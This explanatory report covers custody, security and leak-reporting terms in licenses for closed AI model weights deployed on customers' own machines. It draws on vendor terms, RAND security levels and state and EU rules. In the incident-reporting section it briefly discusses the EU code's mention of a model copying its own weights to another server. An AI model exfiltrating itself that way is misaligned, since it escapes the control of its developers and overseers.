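# Custody terms, audits and remedies in licenses for closed AI model weights

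## What does a customer receive when it licenses a closed model for its own machines?

Companies that develop large AI models usually sell access to them over the internet. The customer sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, and the model stays with the developer. Some customers can't or don't want to work that way. A bank may face rules on where its records can go. A defense laboratory may run its computers on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. Some vendors offer such customers on-premises deployment, in which the model runs on machines the customer controls.

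Anyone who holds the file of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model. The vendor of a closed model keeps its weights confidential, but an on-premises customer holds a copy. The customer therefore takes on custody, which means it is responsible for who can reach or copy the weights, and the vendor relies largely on a contract to protect them. Most of these contracts are secret, so an outsider has to infer their terms from documents that vendors post, installation manuals and a small amount of press reporting.

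### Weights as files

Weights are stored on disk as one or more ordinary files. Anyone with permission to read them can normally copy them, and the copy works as well as the original. Their total size is the number of weights times the space each one takes. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

A customer that uses the model through the vendor's servers has an account and an access key, but not the weights file. The vendor can monitor the traffic, and if it suspends the account or withdraws the model, the customer keeps only the answers it has already received. If the customer has a usable copy of the weights on its own disk, the model will still run after the vendor cancels the account.

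### From contract to running model

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, posts its installation instructions, so outsiders can follow a delivery quite closely. Its *Private Deployment Overview* describes two arrangements. The customer can buy its own servers and graphics processors or rent a private section of a cloud provider's data center. Either way, the customer manages the installation, and the model can run fully cut off from outside networks. Only the first is strictly on-premises, because in the second a cloud company has physical possession of the machines, which adds another party that could in principle reach the weights.

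Cohere's *Private Deployment* explains that, after the contract is in place, the customer receives a license key and a list of the containers it unlocks. A container is a software package that bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Cohere's containers include storage for the model, the software that answers requests and tools for further training. Someone who stole the whole package would have most of what they needed to run the model, apart from the hardware.

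The customer then downloads the package from an online registry. Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments* gives the commands, which use the license ID as both username and password. The download is several gigabytes or more, and the customer may then "replicate this image anywhere". For an air-gapped network, staff download the package on a connected machine and carry it across, usually on a drive. They load it into an internal registry, from which the servers that will run the model fetch it.

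As far as the published commands show, the license ID controls only the download. The command that starts the model specifies the package and the number of graphics processors, but no license key. If Cohere stopped honoring the ID, the customer could not download the next version, but the copies it already had would presumably keep running. A negotiated deployment may well add checks that the public instructions leave out. A customer following those instructions also stores the ID in a configuration file in a form anyone can decode, so a person who reads the file while the license is active can download a copy.

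When the model starts, the server reads the weights from disk into the memory of its accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic. A 200-gigabyte model does not fit on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so the software splits it across three or more. A customer with many users runs several instances of the model, and each one loads a full set of weights. The copies in memory disappear when the power goes off, but those on disk remain, and routine backup software will copy them overnight with the rest of the server unless someone has configured it to skip them.

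Customers also make new versions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own data, can produce a second file as large as the first. A cheaper method stores only a small file of adjustments, which must be used with the original, but an engineer can merge the two into another full-sized model. Compression reduces the 200-gigabyte file to about 50 gigabytes by storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes, usually with some loss of quality. Both processes change the contents of the file, so a search for exact duplicates of the vendor's file will miss the results.

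The table shows the number of copies in a modest installation: an air-gapped network with two servers, one instance of the model on each, two generations of backup, one fully fine-tuned version and one compressed version. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a particular customer.

| Where the copy sits | Copies | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Connected machine used for the download | 1 | Its administrators, and the next user if nobody wipes it |
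| Drive that crossed the air gap | 1 | The person who carried it and whoever stores it |
| Internal registry | 1 | Registry administrators and any account with download rights |
| Server disks | 2 | System administrators, and repair contractors who remove a disk |
| Accelerator memory | 2 | Administrators with full control of the running servers |
| Backups | 2 | Backup operators and any off-site storage company |
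| Fine-tuned version | 1 | The team that trained it |
| Compressed version | 1 | The engineers who made it |

One delivery therefore produces eleven copies, nine of which would remain after a power cut. A careful customer would wipe the first two, but a less careful one would soon have more than eleven, because the fine-tuned version goes through the same registry, servers and backups as the original. Employees can query the model without access to any of these copies. The exposure comes mostly from administrators and contractors, who are far fewer but often have wide access.

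### The delivery to Los Alamos

OpenAI has delivered a model by hand at least once. In January 2025 it announced an agreement with the US national laboratories (*Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*), under which it would work with Microsoft to put one of its "o-series" reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three main US nuclear weapons laboratories, would share the model.

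In May 2025, OpenAI staff accompanied by armed security brought the weights of the model o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, reported this in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published that April. Los Alamos runs its computers as a closed system with no link to the wider internet. Researchers first used the model for general science. In August, according to Vox, the laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer to a secure network for weapons research, which cut off some earlier projects. A statement of August 28 from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirms that o3 was running on Venado on a classified network, though it dates the move only to "earlier this year".

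The guards protected the weights in the briefcases only during the journey. After installation, the weights were files on a government computer, and their safety depended on the laboratory's administrators and security rules. There is no public information on whether OpenAI encrypted the files, who kept the drives or what contract governs them. Los Alamos is also about as well guarded as a customer can be, while a commercial customer that follows Cohere's public instructions simply gets a license ID and a download.

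### Which vendors offer this

The term "on-premises" covers very different degrees of customer control. Cohere is at the high end, since its customers run the machines and can copy the package. Mistral AI, a French developer, is close to it. In May 2025 it launched Mistral Medium 3 without publishing the weights, and offered businesses the option of hosting the model themselves. Both companies have published the weights of some of their other models, and custody terms do little to protect weights that are already public.

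Google began offering its most capable models for on-premises use in 2025. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first proprietary frontier model available on premises, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic did not support on-premises use of their latest models. Gemini runs on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that runs in the customer's building. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* lists an air-gapped version and a connected one, whose hardware Google manages. According to Google Cloud, customers can also get Gemini on Nvidia systems that they buy from Google or through their own suppliers.

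Cirrascale, a US company that rents out AI computing, offers Gemini both connected and fully air-gapped. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told the interviewer in *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* that either Cirrascale or the customer owns the machine and that it is "completely outside of Google". The weights are protected by confidential computing, a hardware feature that keeps a running program's memory encrypted, and the model disappears when the machine is unplugged. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* also directs developers to training on protecting weights in use. If the protection holds, a customer can own the server and still be unable to read the weights or make most of the copies in the table above.

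In December 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that Claude would run inside customers' data centers for the first time, through a product called AWS AI Factories. The terms are different again. The customer supplies the space and electricity, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, installs and operates the equipment. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the available models include Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with the more powerful Claude Fable in a limited number of regions. Wheatley described the Turkish bank Akbank as already using the service, while Amazon listed it among the organizations "looking to" bring Claude on-premises.

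Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) and Boero's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) both report that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way. According to Business Quarter, the equipment stays connected to an AWS region for management, and customers do not operate the models themselves.

These AWS installations are in the bank's building, but AWS has custody in most of the ways that matter. Amazon wrote that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic", which suggests that the important promises about the weights are between those two companies. The customer's contract would then need to cover less, mainly physical access to the room. This is an inference, because the agreement between Amazon and Anthropic is not public.

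In 2025, TechTarget found that Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, had no on-premises version of that service. Customers could move the connection points closer to their data, but the models stayed in the cloud. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would bring its coding agent, Codex, to "on-premises enterprise environments" through a partnership with the computer maker Dell. The announcement is weak evidence that Dell's customers receive any weights, because an agent can work beside the customer's files while the model behind it runs on the vendor's servers. Los Alamos remains the clearest known case in which OpenAI delivered weights for a customer's own computer.

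### The contract documents

A license of this kind normally consists of several documents. A master agreement sets the general rules on matters such as confidentiality, liability and termination. An order form records which models the customer is licensing, for how long, at what price and perhaps at which sites. The vendor may add terms that it posts on its website and changes from time to time. If the customer buys through a reseller, the license also includes the reseller's paperwork.

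OpenAI, for example, adds its *Service terms* (2026), a web page last updated on November 13, to its master agreement, the OpenAI Services Agreement. The page prevails where the two conflict, so somebody who reads only the signed agreement can get the rules wrong. A large customer would have good reason to negotiate the opposite order, so that OpenAI could not alter the deal by changing a web page.

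Section 10 of the posted page deals with "Licensed Materials", meaning software, code, data and other works that a customer installs on its own systems. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, a log of changes to the page, dates the section to June 2, 2026. The section lets the customer copy the materials and install them on systems it manages, but not modify or redistribute them. "Data" is broad enough to include weights. But the customer may use the materials only with OpenAI's services or to connect to them, which fits a program like Codex much better than a model on an isolated network. The section is a useful sample of how OpenAI drafts such terms, but it is probably not the contract that covers o3 at Los Alamos.

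Reseller documents are sometimes easier to find, because governments buy through public price lists. Carahsoft, a company that resells software to US agencies, posts a version of the OpenAI agreement for those buyers. It follows the standard text closely, including the ban on bypassing protective measures. A sentence in OpenAI's standard text binds a customer to an outside company's terms as soon as the customer accesses that company's service, but the corresponding clause in Carahsoft's version lacks that sentence. The two versions may date from different months, or the omission could be deliberate, because US procurement rules restrict agreements that bind an agency through mere use.

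Negotiated agreements are seldom made public because they usually contain a clause that keeps their terms confidential. The vendor does not want later customers to see what it conceded on price or liability, and the customer does not want to publish a description of its security. US securities rules generally require a listed company to file a contract only when it is material and falls outside the ordinary course of business, and even then the company can redact sensitive parts. US freedom-of-information law exempts confidential commercial information and classified records, so most of the Los Alamos paperwork is probably unavailable to the public.

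## What must the customer do to protect the weights, and who may touch them?

Most published licenses require the customer to keep the weights confidential but let the customer decide how. Some add a minimum level of care, and Google lists specific security measures. The customer's employees can normally use the model, and so can its contractors, usually on condition that they need access and have promised in writing to keep it secret. Large customers negotiate, so a bank or a defense ministry may have signed quite different terms. But a vendor's lawyers usually start from the published license, so a private contract probably has similar clauses with more detail.

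### What the published licenses require

Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) cover customers who get its models through a cloud company or a reseller. If a customer has access to the weights, Section 2.5 requires it to protect them with measures "at least as stringent" as those it uses for its own confidential information of similar sensitivity. A bank, for example, would have to guard the weights about as well as its own trading models. Section 9, the general confidentiality clause, also requires at least the care a reasonable person would take with such information, so a customer can't use carelessness with its own secrets as a defense.

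Section 2.1 requires the customer to follow any "documentation, guidelines, or policies" that Mistral provides, so Mistral could arguably impose further security controls without renegotiating. Section 2.2 works against security by banning penetration testing (authorized attacks that look for a system's weak points) of Mistral's products. The customer can presumably still test its own network, but not the software that holds the weights.

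In March, Mistral AI (2026) posted additional terms for customers who deploy its products on their own infrastructure under a direct contract. Under these terms, the customer is solely responsible for configuring its machines, and Mistral's configuration advice is "recommendations only". The terms contain no security standard, so any standard has to come from the main agreement or the order form.

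Cohere's Client License Agreement, last updated on July 20, 2026, covers customers who buy through a reseller. Section 3(a) makes the client "solely responsible" for the security of its environment. This mainly protects Cohere, because a client that suffers a break-in can't blame the vendor. Section 8 treats Cohere's products as confidential information, which the client must "protect and keep confidential", but it doesn't specify a level of care. Cohere could argue that any leak breaches this promise, and the client could answer that a court should read in only a duty of reasonable care. Ontario law governs the agreement, and the text alone doesn't settle the point.

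Cohere may have a more specific list that it doesn't publish. Under a schedule to the agreement, clients may install North, the company's platform for AI agents, only in an environment that meets Cohere's "minimum requirements". Those could be security controls or just the number of graphics processors.

Cohere's security clause is more detailed when the customer gets no weights. The terms that Cohere (2026) posts for online marketplaces, where another company hosts the models, require each side to protect the other's secrets with industry-standard precautions, at least as strict as those it takes with its own similar information. The clause is probably more detailed because it protects customers' secrets as well as Cohere's, which gives customers a reason to want it to be precise.

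NVIDIA licenses software for on-premises use and defines a model to include its weights. The customer must protect NVIDIA's confidential information as carefully as its own, and with at least reasonable care. This duty expires five years after NVIDIA discloses the information, even if the license is still running. If a customer received confidential weights in January 2027, its duty to protect them would end in January 2032. The separate ban on unauthorized copying and distribution has no such time limit.

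Pruna AI sells software that compresses models. An appendix to its *Terms and Conditions* covers the delivery of weights to companies that run models for their own users. Both sides must keep each other's information "strictly confidential" until five years after the agreement ends. Like Cohere, Pruna does not specify how carefully that information must be protected.

Google's terms for the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud go much further. Only "Designated Persons" may access the software and models. These are a reasonable number of employees or agents who need access to deploy or maintain the service. The customer must ensure that nobody else can copy, download, back up or modify the software and models. It must use access controls and logs, limit external storage devices, scan for vulnerabilities, and run firewalls and intrusion detection. It must also keep the machines in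 secured rooms, watch the building, register and escort visitors, and track who has custody of each storage device. The June 2024 terms already had the same list (Google, 2024).

Under the same terms, Google provides the foundation models in the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform API, the service through which programs query Gemini, only as part of a system that Google operates. It does not license those models to the customer, which may not download any part of them, so the list doesn't mean that customers receive Google's best weights. The customer must still guard the room, because the list covers any hardware that stores Google's models.

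| License | Level of protection | Measures named | Who may have access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, through a partner | Same as the customer's own similar secrets, and at least reasonable care | None | Directors, employees and consultants, as far as necessary |
| Cohere, through a reseller | No level given | Secure, unshared login credentials | Employees and contractors |
| NVIDIA | Same as the customer's own similar secrets, and at least reasonable care | Secure login information | Employees, contractors, affiliates, auditors and advisers who need to know |
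| Pruna AI | "Strictly confidential", no level given | A secure login system | Employees, trainees, temporary workers, and staff of authorized contractors or partners |
| Google, air-gapped | Reasonable measures, which must include a list | Access controls, logs, limits on external drives, secured rooms and others | A reasonable number of employees or agents who deploy or maintain the service |

### Relative and fixed standards of care

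A standard of care is the level of protection that a contract requires. Mistral and NVIDIA use a relative standard, which depends on how the customer treats its own secrets. A fixed standard is a list of controls that applies whatever the customer does elsewhere. Google's terms mix the two. They name the measures but require only that they be "reasonable", so a customer could claim to comply whether it keeps access logs for a week or for five years.

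Suppose an engineer at a hospital copies the compressed version of a model, about 50 gigabytes, to a laptop to work on it at home, and somebody steals the laptop. A report by RAND, a US research organization, includes many such cases, among them the theft of a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million people.

Under Mistral's terms, the two sides would have to agree on which of the hospital's own secrets are about as sensitive as the weights. Patient records are the obvious candidate, but the hospital protects them mainly because privacy law requires it. If it lets doctors carry those records on encrypted laptops, it could argue that an encrypted laptop was good enough for the weights. Mistral would reply that no reasonable person lets a file worth many millions leave the building, and the dispute could last a long time. Under Google's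 terms, the hospital has probably broken the contract if the engineer was not a Designated Person or if it had no record of who held the laptop. Under Cohere's terms, the loss itself may be a breach.

Vendors still have reasons to accept a relative standard, which requires the customer to protect the weights as it protects its own secrets. It's quick to negotiate, since the customer promises only to do what it already does. With some customers it also gives the vendor more protection. A nuclear weapons laboratory that treats the weights like its own secrets will do far more than a software company would dare to ask. But the vendor usually doesn't know how an ordinary customer protects its secrets when it signs, and two customers who pay the same price for the same model may owe it very different levels of protection.

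A fixed list is easier to check, but a customer that has done everything on it can say that it kept its promise even if the weights leaked through a hole that nobody thought of. Lists also go out of date. Google deals with this by writing that the measures "include, but are not limited to" those it names, so the customer has an open-ended duty on top of the list. A customer with bargaining power would ask for a closed list that counts as full compliance. Much of the negotiation is probably about which side carries the risk of a leak that the list would not have prevented.

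### RAND's security levels as a model for the list

The best-known list of controls for weights is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024 after interviewing 31 experts. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. These are amateurs for SL1 and professionals who spend modest effort on a target for SL2. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

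| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the added measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups and insiders | Fewer people with access, a program against insider threats, regular penetration tests | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, a log of every access, hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
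| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence | 8 |

RAND wrote these levels for AI developers, so a vendor that wanted to turn them into a license schedule for a customer would have to choose the measures that matter for a copy on somebody else's machines. The most likely candidates are encryption, access logs, two-person approval and limits on outbound traffic, and the schedule would have to describe each in some detail to be of much use.

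Encryption scrambles the file so that it is useless without a key. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, and keeping them on secure servers and off local devices. A thief who has the key can still read a stolen backup drive, so the schedule must specify where the customer keeps the key and who can use it. The schedule must also cover the running server, which normally decrypts the weights to use them. Confidential computing, which keeps the memory encrypted too, is one of the measures RAND adds at SL4. Encryption isn't on Google's list, perhaps because Google supplies a system that already encrypts the weights.

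An access log records who opened or copied the weights file and when. It isn't much use if the administrator who copied the weights can also edit the log, so a good clause would require the customer to store it on a separate system that someone else controls. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware that protects the log from tampering.

Under two-person approval, an administrator cannot access the weights until a second one agrees. This guards against employees who take bribes and those who are deceived into helping. RAND points out that a spy can pretend to be somebody else and invent a goal that the employee shares, so the employee may never know whom they are helping. Anthropic announced two-person approval for access to weights, among other controls, when it tightened its own security in May 2025. A large bank could manage two-person approval easily, but a small hospital with a single administrator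 on the night shift would need an exception for emergencies, which an attacker could then use.

Limits on outbound traffic work because the weights are much larger than the model's answers. If the servers can send out only one megabit per second, a 200-gigabyte file takes about eighteen and a half days to send, which gives security staff that long to notice. The same connection carries about 20,000 words of English a second, enough for a few hundred people asking questions. But the 50-gigabyte version would take less than five days, and the limit doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a portable drive. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits very useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

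An air-gapped customer may still have outbound traffic to limit. One expert told RAND that secret and top-secret networks whose operators test for leaks had about 300 unintended communications with the outside each year. A schedule could require the customer to run such tests and to control USB drives, which RAND describes as the usual route out of an isolated network.

Advice for developers about backups doesn't suit customers. RAND's guide recommends making regular backups of weights and storing them securely. A developer that loses its only copy has lost the model, but a customer can ask the vendor for another. The vendor might therefore want to ban backups of the weights or allow only one. Google allows "a reasonable number of copies" for backup, which is generous given how strict its other terms are.

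Choosing which level to demand is harder. A later RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights noted that measures at the lower levels are close to common industry practice. A well-run bank may therefore already have most of them. SL4 would be a large and expensive project for almost any commercial customer. Vendors may not have reached SL4 either, which would make it awkward for them to require it of a hospital. In *Security*, an undated talk posted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading AI labs were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3.

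It would still have good reason to ask for SL3, because a thief will go for the least protected copy. RAND makes this point about developers' own spare copies, which the security team may not know about. The modest installation in the previous section had eleven copies, and giving SL3 protection only to those on the main servers would leave the model as a whole below SL3.

A vendor could cite a standard that others maintain instead of writing its own schedule. NIST, the US standards agency, is preparing sets of controls for AI systems that cover model weights, based on the SP 800-53 catalog that US government agencies already use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for the highest security level, which RAND had called unachievable two years earlier. It is designed for AI data centers, so it would suit few customers outside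 government. Citing an outside standard also helps keep the requirements up to date, provided that the contract refers to the current version and not the one in force when the parties signed.

### Employees, contractors and the need to know

Users don't need access to the files, so a contract could have one rule for them and a much stricter one for the administrators who can copy the weights. Only Google's license, of the five, clearly does this, since its Designated Persons are the people who deploy and maintain the system. Cohere has a single category of "Users", which covers employees and contractors. NVIDIA's equivalent category even includes enrolled students if the customer is a university.

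The other licenses rely mostly on the phrase "need to know" or similar wording. NVIDIA lets the customer share confidential information only with people who need it for their work under the agreement. Mistral allows disclosure to directors, employees and consultants "to the extent necessary". These rules are sensible, but they let the customer decide who needs access, and no license caps the number of people. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of authorized people is cut to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or impossible. The number matters less when the system tightly restricts what each person can do with the weights.

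Most companies also depend on outsiders to run their computers, so it matters which outsiders the license covers. Mistral's list includes "consultants" but not contractors. A specialist who advises on the installation is surely a consultant, but the company that stores the backup tapes or the technician who replaces a broken disk may not be. One clause of Cohere's text lets contractors use the products, while the confidentiality clause permits disclosure only when the law compels it. Cohere presumably doesn't intend this conflict, but a careful customer would ask for a correction.

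Mistral, NVIDIA and Pruna all require the outsiders to accept confidentiality duties as strict as the customer's own, and Mistral specifies a written agreement. Passing a duty on by contract like this is called a flow-down. It gives the customer a claim against a careless contractor, but the vendor normally has no claim under that contract because it didn't sign. Software companies have ended up in court over customers' contractors. NVIDIA reduces the problem by treating anything done by its customer's personnel, including contractors, as the customer's own act. Cohere's marketplace terms have a similar rule for subcontractors. Its Client License Agreement has no such rule, though it makes the client responsible for misuse of its login credentials.

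A written promise also does little to keep people out. In April 2026, people without permission reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organizations. They reportedly got in through a third-party vendor's systems. The report was about use of the model, and nobody reported any copying of weights.

The incident still matters for custody because it shows how access widens. Anthropic had chosen a short list of organizations, but the number of people who could reach the model depended on how a supplier managed its accounts. The same thing can happen to an on-premises customer whose contractor has an account on the internal registry. The consequences would be worse, since an intruder with download rights there could take the whole weights file.

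RAND gives an older example of the same weakness. Attackers used a login stolen from a subcontractor to break into the US Office of Personnel Management, which kept background-check forms on tens of millions of people. The subcontractor had presumably promised to meet the security requirements, but controls on the account itself would have been more useful. For model weights, such controls could include an expiry date, a separate login for each person and no right to download. Cohere forbids people to share a login. None of the five licenses explicitly requires the customer to close a contractor's account when the job ends, although Google's limit on who may have access implies it.

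### Barred countries, nationality and clearances

The published terms restrict users by location much more than by nationality. Cohere forbids clients to use its products from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Syria, counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China, and can add other places by notifying the client. The rule depends on where the user is, so a Chinese citizen in Toronto can use the model, but a Canadian colleague visiting Hong Kong can't, even over the company's private network.

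NVIDIA bars exports, without the required license, to countries under US or local restrictions. Its list of examples is similar to Cohere's but leaves out China and adds the occupied regions of Ukraine. The ban also covers military users and anyone who would use the technology for weapons of mass destruction. Mistral only requires the customer to obey trade, sanctions and export-control laws. Cohere requires that too, on top of its list of places, so under either license a customer with offices in many countries has to work out which laws apply.

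US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so nationality can matter if a model's weights are controlled. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule that would have put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list, but in May it announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Ordinary commercial weights therefore raise the issue less often than they might have. A model that a defense contractor has fine-tuned on controlled technical data can still raise it, because the data may be recoverable from the new weights. Cohere's agreement bans unauthorized disclosure of controlled technical information, but the ban applies to how the client uses the product.

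None of the five licenses requires citizenship or a security clearance. A private contract for a classified system almost certainly does in effect, because the government already requires clearances for anyone who works on the network. At Los Alamos, for example, people with access to the weights of o3 must meet the laboratory's rules regardless of OpenAI's contract. OpenAI would need a clause about its own staff, who must also have clearances to help with repairs.

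A vendor can't simply copy such a rule into a contract with a US bank. Federal law generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over permanent residents and refugees, unless another law or a government contract requires it. A bank that barred permanent residents from the work just to satisfy a software license could face a discrimination claim. Background checks, training and a named list of administrators are safer requirements, and probably more useful.

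### Whether vendors must pass these duties on

Several laws and company policies now require large AI developers to protect their weights. They were mostly written with the developer's own data centers in mind, and it isn't always clear how they apply to a copy in a customer's building.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a clear answer. Developers that sign it promise to secure their most capable models until they publish the weights or securely delete them. A customer's copy is neither published nor deleted, so the promise appears to cover it. The code's measures include a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encryption, and alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device. A developer can't do these things on a customer's machines without the customer's help, which it would have to get by contract, but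 the code doesn't require any particular clause.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that must include how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized transfer. The statute does not define "unreleased". It could mean unpublished, which would include the customer's copy, or not yet provided to anyone outside the company, in which case the duty ends on delivery to the first customer. The first reading makes more sense, since a leak from a customer does as much harm as a leak from the developer, but the second is a natural use of the word in the software business.

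The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed limited the security duty to models within the developer's control, which arguably excluded weights on a customer's machines. Later amendments brought the act close to California's, so the same doubt about unreleased weights will probably apply. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Both states let the developer decide what goes into its framework. But California forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with it, and this may matter more than the wording about weights. A developer that promises SL3 protection for a model, without excluding customers' copies, would risk breaking that rule if it then delivered the weights under a contract that required only reasonable care.

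The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing dangerous capabilities, required Anthropic to document how a model that needed stronger security would get it even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so this requirement is more a precedent than a current promise. But Amazon's statement that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements suggests that Anthropic still works this way.

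OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires strong security controls for models that reach a high level of dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommends protection roughly equal to RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what the model can do. Both mainly cover the company's own systems, and neither has separate rules for customers who hold weights. Google's contract terms for air-gapped customers don't mention RAND's levels, although several of the measures they list would fit SL2 or SL3.

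These rules put the most pressure on the companies that are least willing to hand over weights. Cohere and Mistral, which hand them over routinely, may avoid many of the requirements. The laws in California and New York apply in full only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and very large training runs. The European code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is free to download. This exemption probably covers many of the models that businesses run on their own machines. For those models, the customer must provide only the protection that the vendor requires in the license.

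## When must the customer report a leak?

Mistral requires customers who hold its weights to report a leak immediately, while Cohere's published license has no clause about reporting one. Several laws set deadlines for reporting security incidents to regulators, the government or patients, but none of the seven sets of rules compared below requires the customer to tell the vendor, so a vendor that wants to hear about a leak needs to require it in the contract.

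### What the published clauses require

Mistral AI's terms for customers who use their own infrastructure require the customer to email Mistral immediately about "any suspected or actual unauthorized disclosure or access" to its products or their weights. The customer must state at least when the incident happened, which product it affected, its nature and impact, and what the customer has done or plans to do about it. The customer must also take any steps Mistral reasonably requests to limit the damage, and pay for them. These duties continue after the contract ends, since a forgotten backup can leak years later.

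For customers who buy through a partner, Mistral AI asks for the same immediate notice with the same details, but its clause on weights doesn't mention suspected incidents. The general confidentiality clause covers most of these, because it requires the customer to report "promptly" any security incident that may lead to disclosure.

Suppose a hospital finds an intruder on a server next to its model registry, with no evidence that the intruder reached the weights. The direct terms require the hospital to report this immediately and give the four details, while the partner terms require it to report promptly and don't list any details to include. Neither document sets a deadline in hours, so the parties could argue about whether Monday morning is soon enough to report an intrusion found on Friday night.

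The list of details could also delay the notice. A customer often doesn't know when an intruder got in, and a cautious lawyer may hold the notice until someone finds out. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers file a report that records which facts they don't have yet. A license could similarly require a one-line warning within hours and the details later.

Cohere's license for clients who buy through a reseller requires them to protect its products and submit usage reports. It does not expressly require a client to tell Cohere if it discovers that a stranger has downloaded the model from its registry. Cohere could argue that a duty to "protect" the product includes a warning when protection fails, but that argument is weak. The reseller's contract may have a notice clause, but the notice might go only to the reseller, and Cohere would then depend on the reseller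 to pass it on. Cohere's direct contracts are private, but they quite possibly have a notice clause too, since such clauses are common in business software contracts.

### What the law requires

The table compares the legal deadlines. The first three rules apply to the developer of the model and the other four to customers.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Does theft of weights alone count? |
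|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, including theft of weights that results in death or injury | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened | No |
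| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach to which the model's involvement led | Developer that signed the code to the EU's AI Office | 5 days after learning of the model's involvement | Probably, but the wording is unclear |
| US bank rule | An incident that materially disrupts the bank, or is reasonably likely to | Bank to its federal regulator | 36 hours after the bank determines that it happened | Normally no |
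| DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance | A major computer incident | Financial company to its national regulator | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | Sometimes, if an intruder broke into an important system |
| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | A breach of unsecured patient information | Hospital to patients and the federal health department, and sometimes the media | 60 days after discovery at the latest; small breaches go to the department once a year | No, unless the weights reveal patient information |
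| US defense contractor rule | A cyber incident affecting a system that handles protected defense information, or that information | Contractor to the Department of Defense | 72 hours after discovery | Probably, if the thief came in over a network |

Under both the California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and the New York amendments in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a thief puts a leading model online, neither law requires a report of the theft until somebody gets hurt. Both laws' 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury doesn't cover a theft that has injured nobody, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

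These reporting duties cover any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, even if its revenue is too low for other parts of the laws to apply.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explicitly mentions "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", meaning their unauthorized transfer out of a system. The deadline applies when the "involvement" of the model led to the breach. That clearly covers a model that copies itself to another server. It is less clear whether it covers a contractor copying the file to a portable drive, because the model is stolen but plays no part in the theft.

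The parentheses around "self-" suggest that the drafters meant both cases. But the code adopts the definitions in the EU's AI Act, which defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. Recital 115 of the Act also discusses model theft under security rather than incident reporting. A vendor that has signed the code would be wise to report either kind of theft, since a late report would be harder to explain than an unnecessary one.

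The US bank rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2023), mainly covers disruption. An incident counts if it materially disrupts a bank's service to customers, disrupts a business line whose failure would cause a material loss of revenue, or threatens the country's financial stability. Copying a file does none of these things, so if someone stole a copy of a model from a bank, the bank might not have to report it under this rule, even if the model were worth billions to its vendor.

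DORA is broader because a successful malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss can require a report if it affects critical services. The deadlines are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* (2025). Companies have had trouble with the three-part test for critical services. One submitter asked the European Banking Authority whether an incident must meet all three parts, warning that otherwise almost every incident at a regulated company would count as major.

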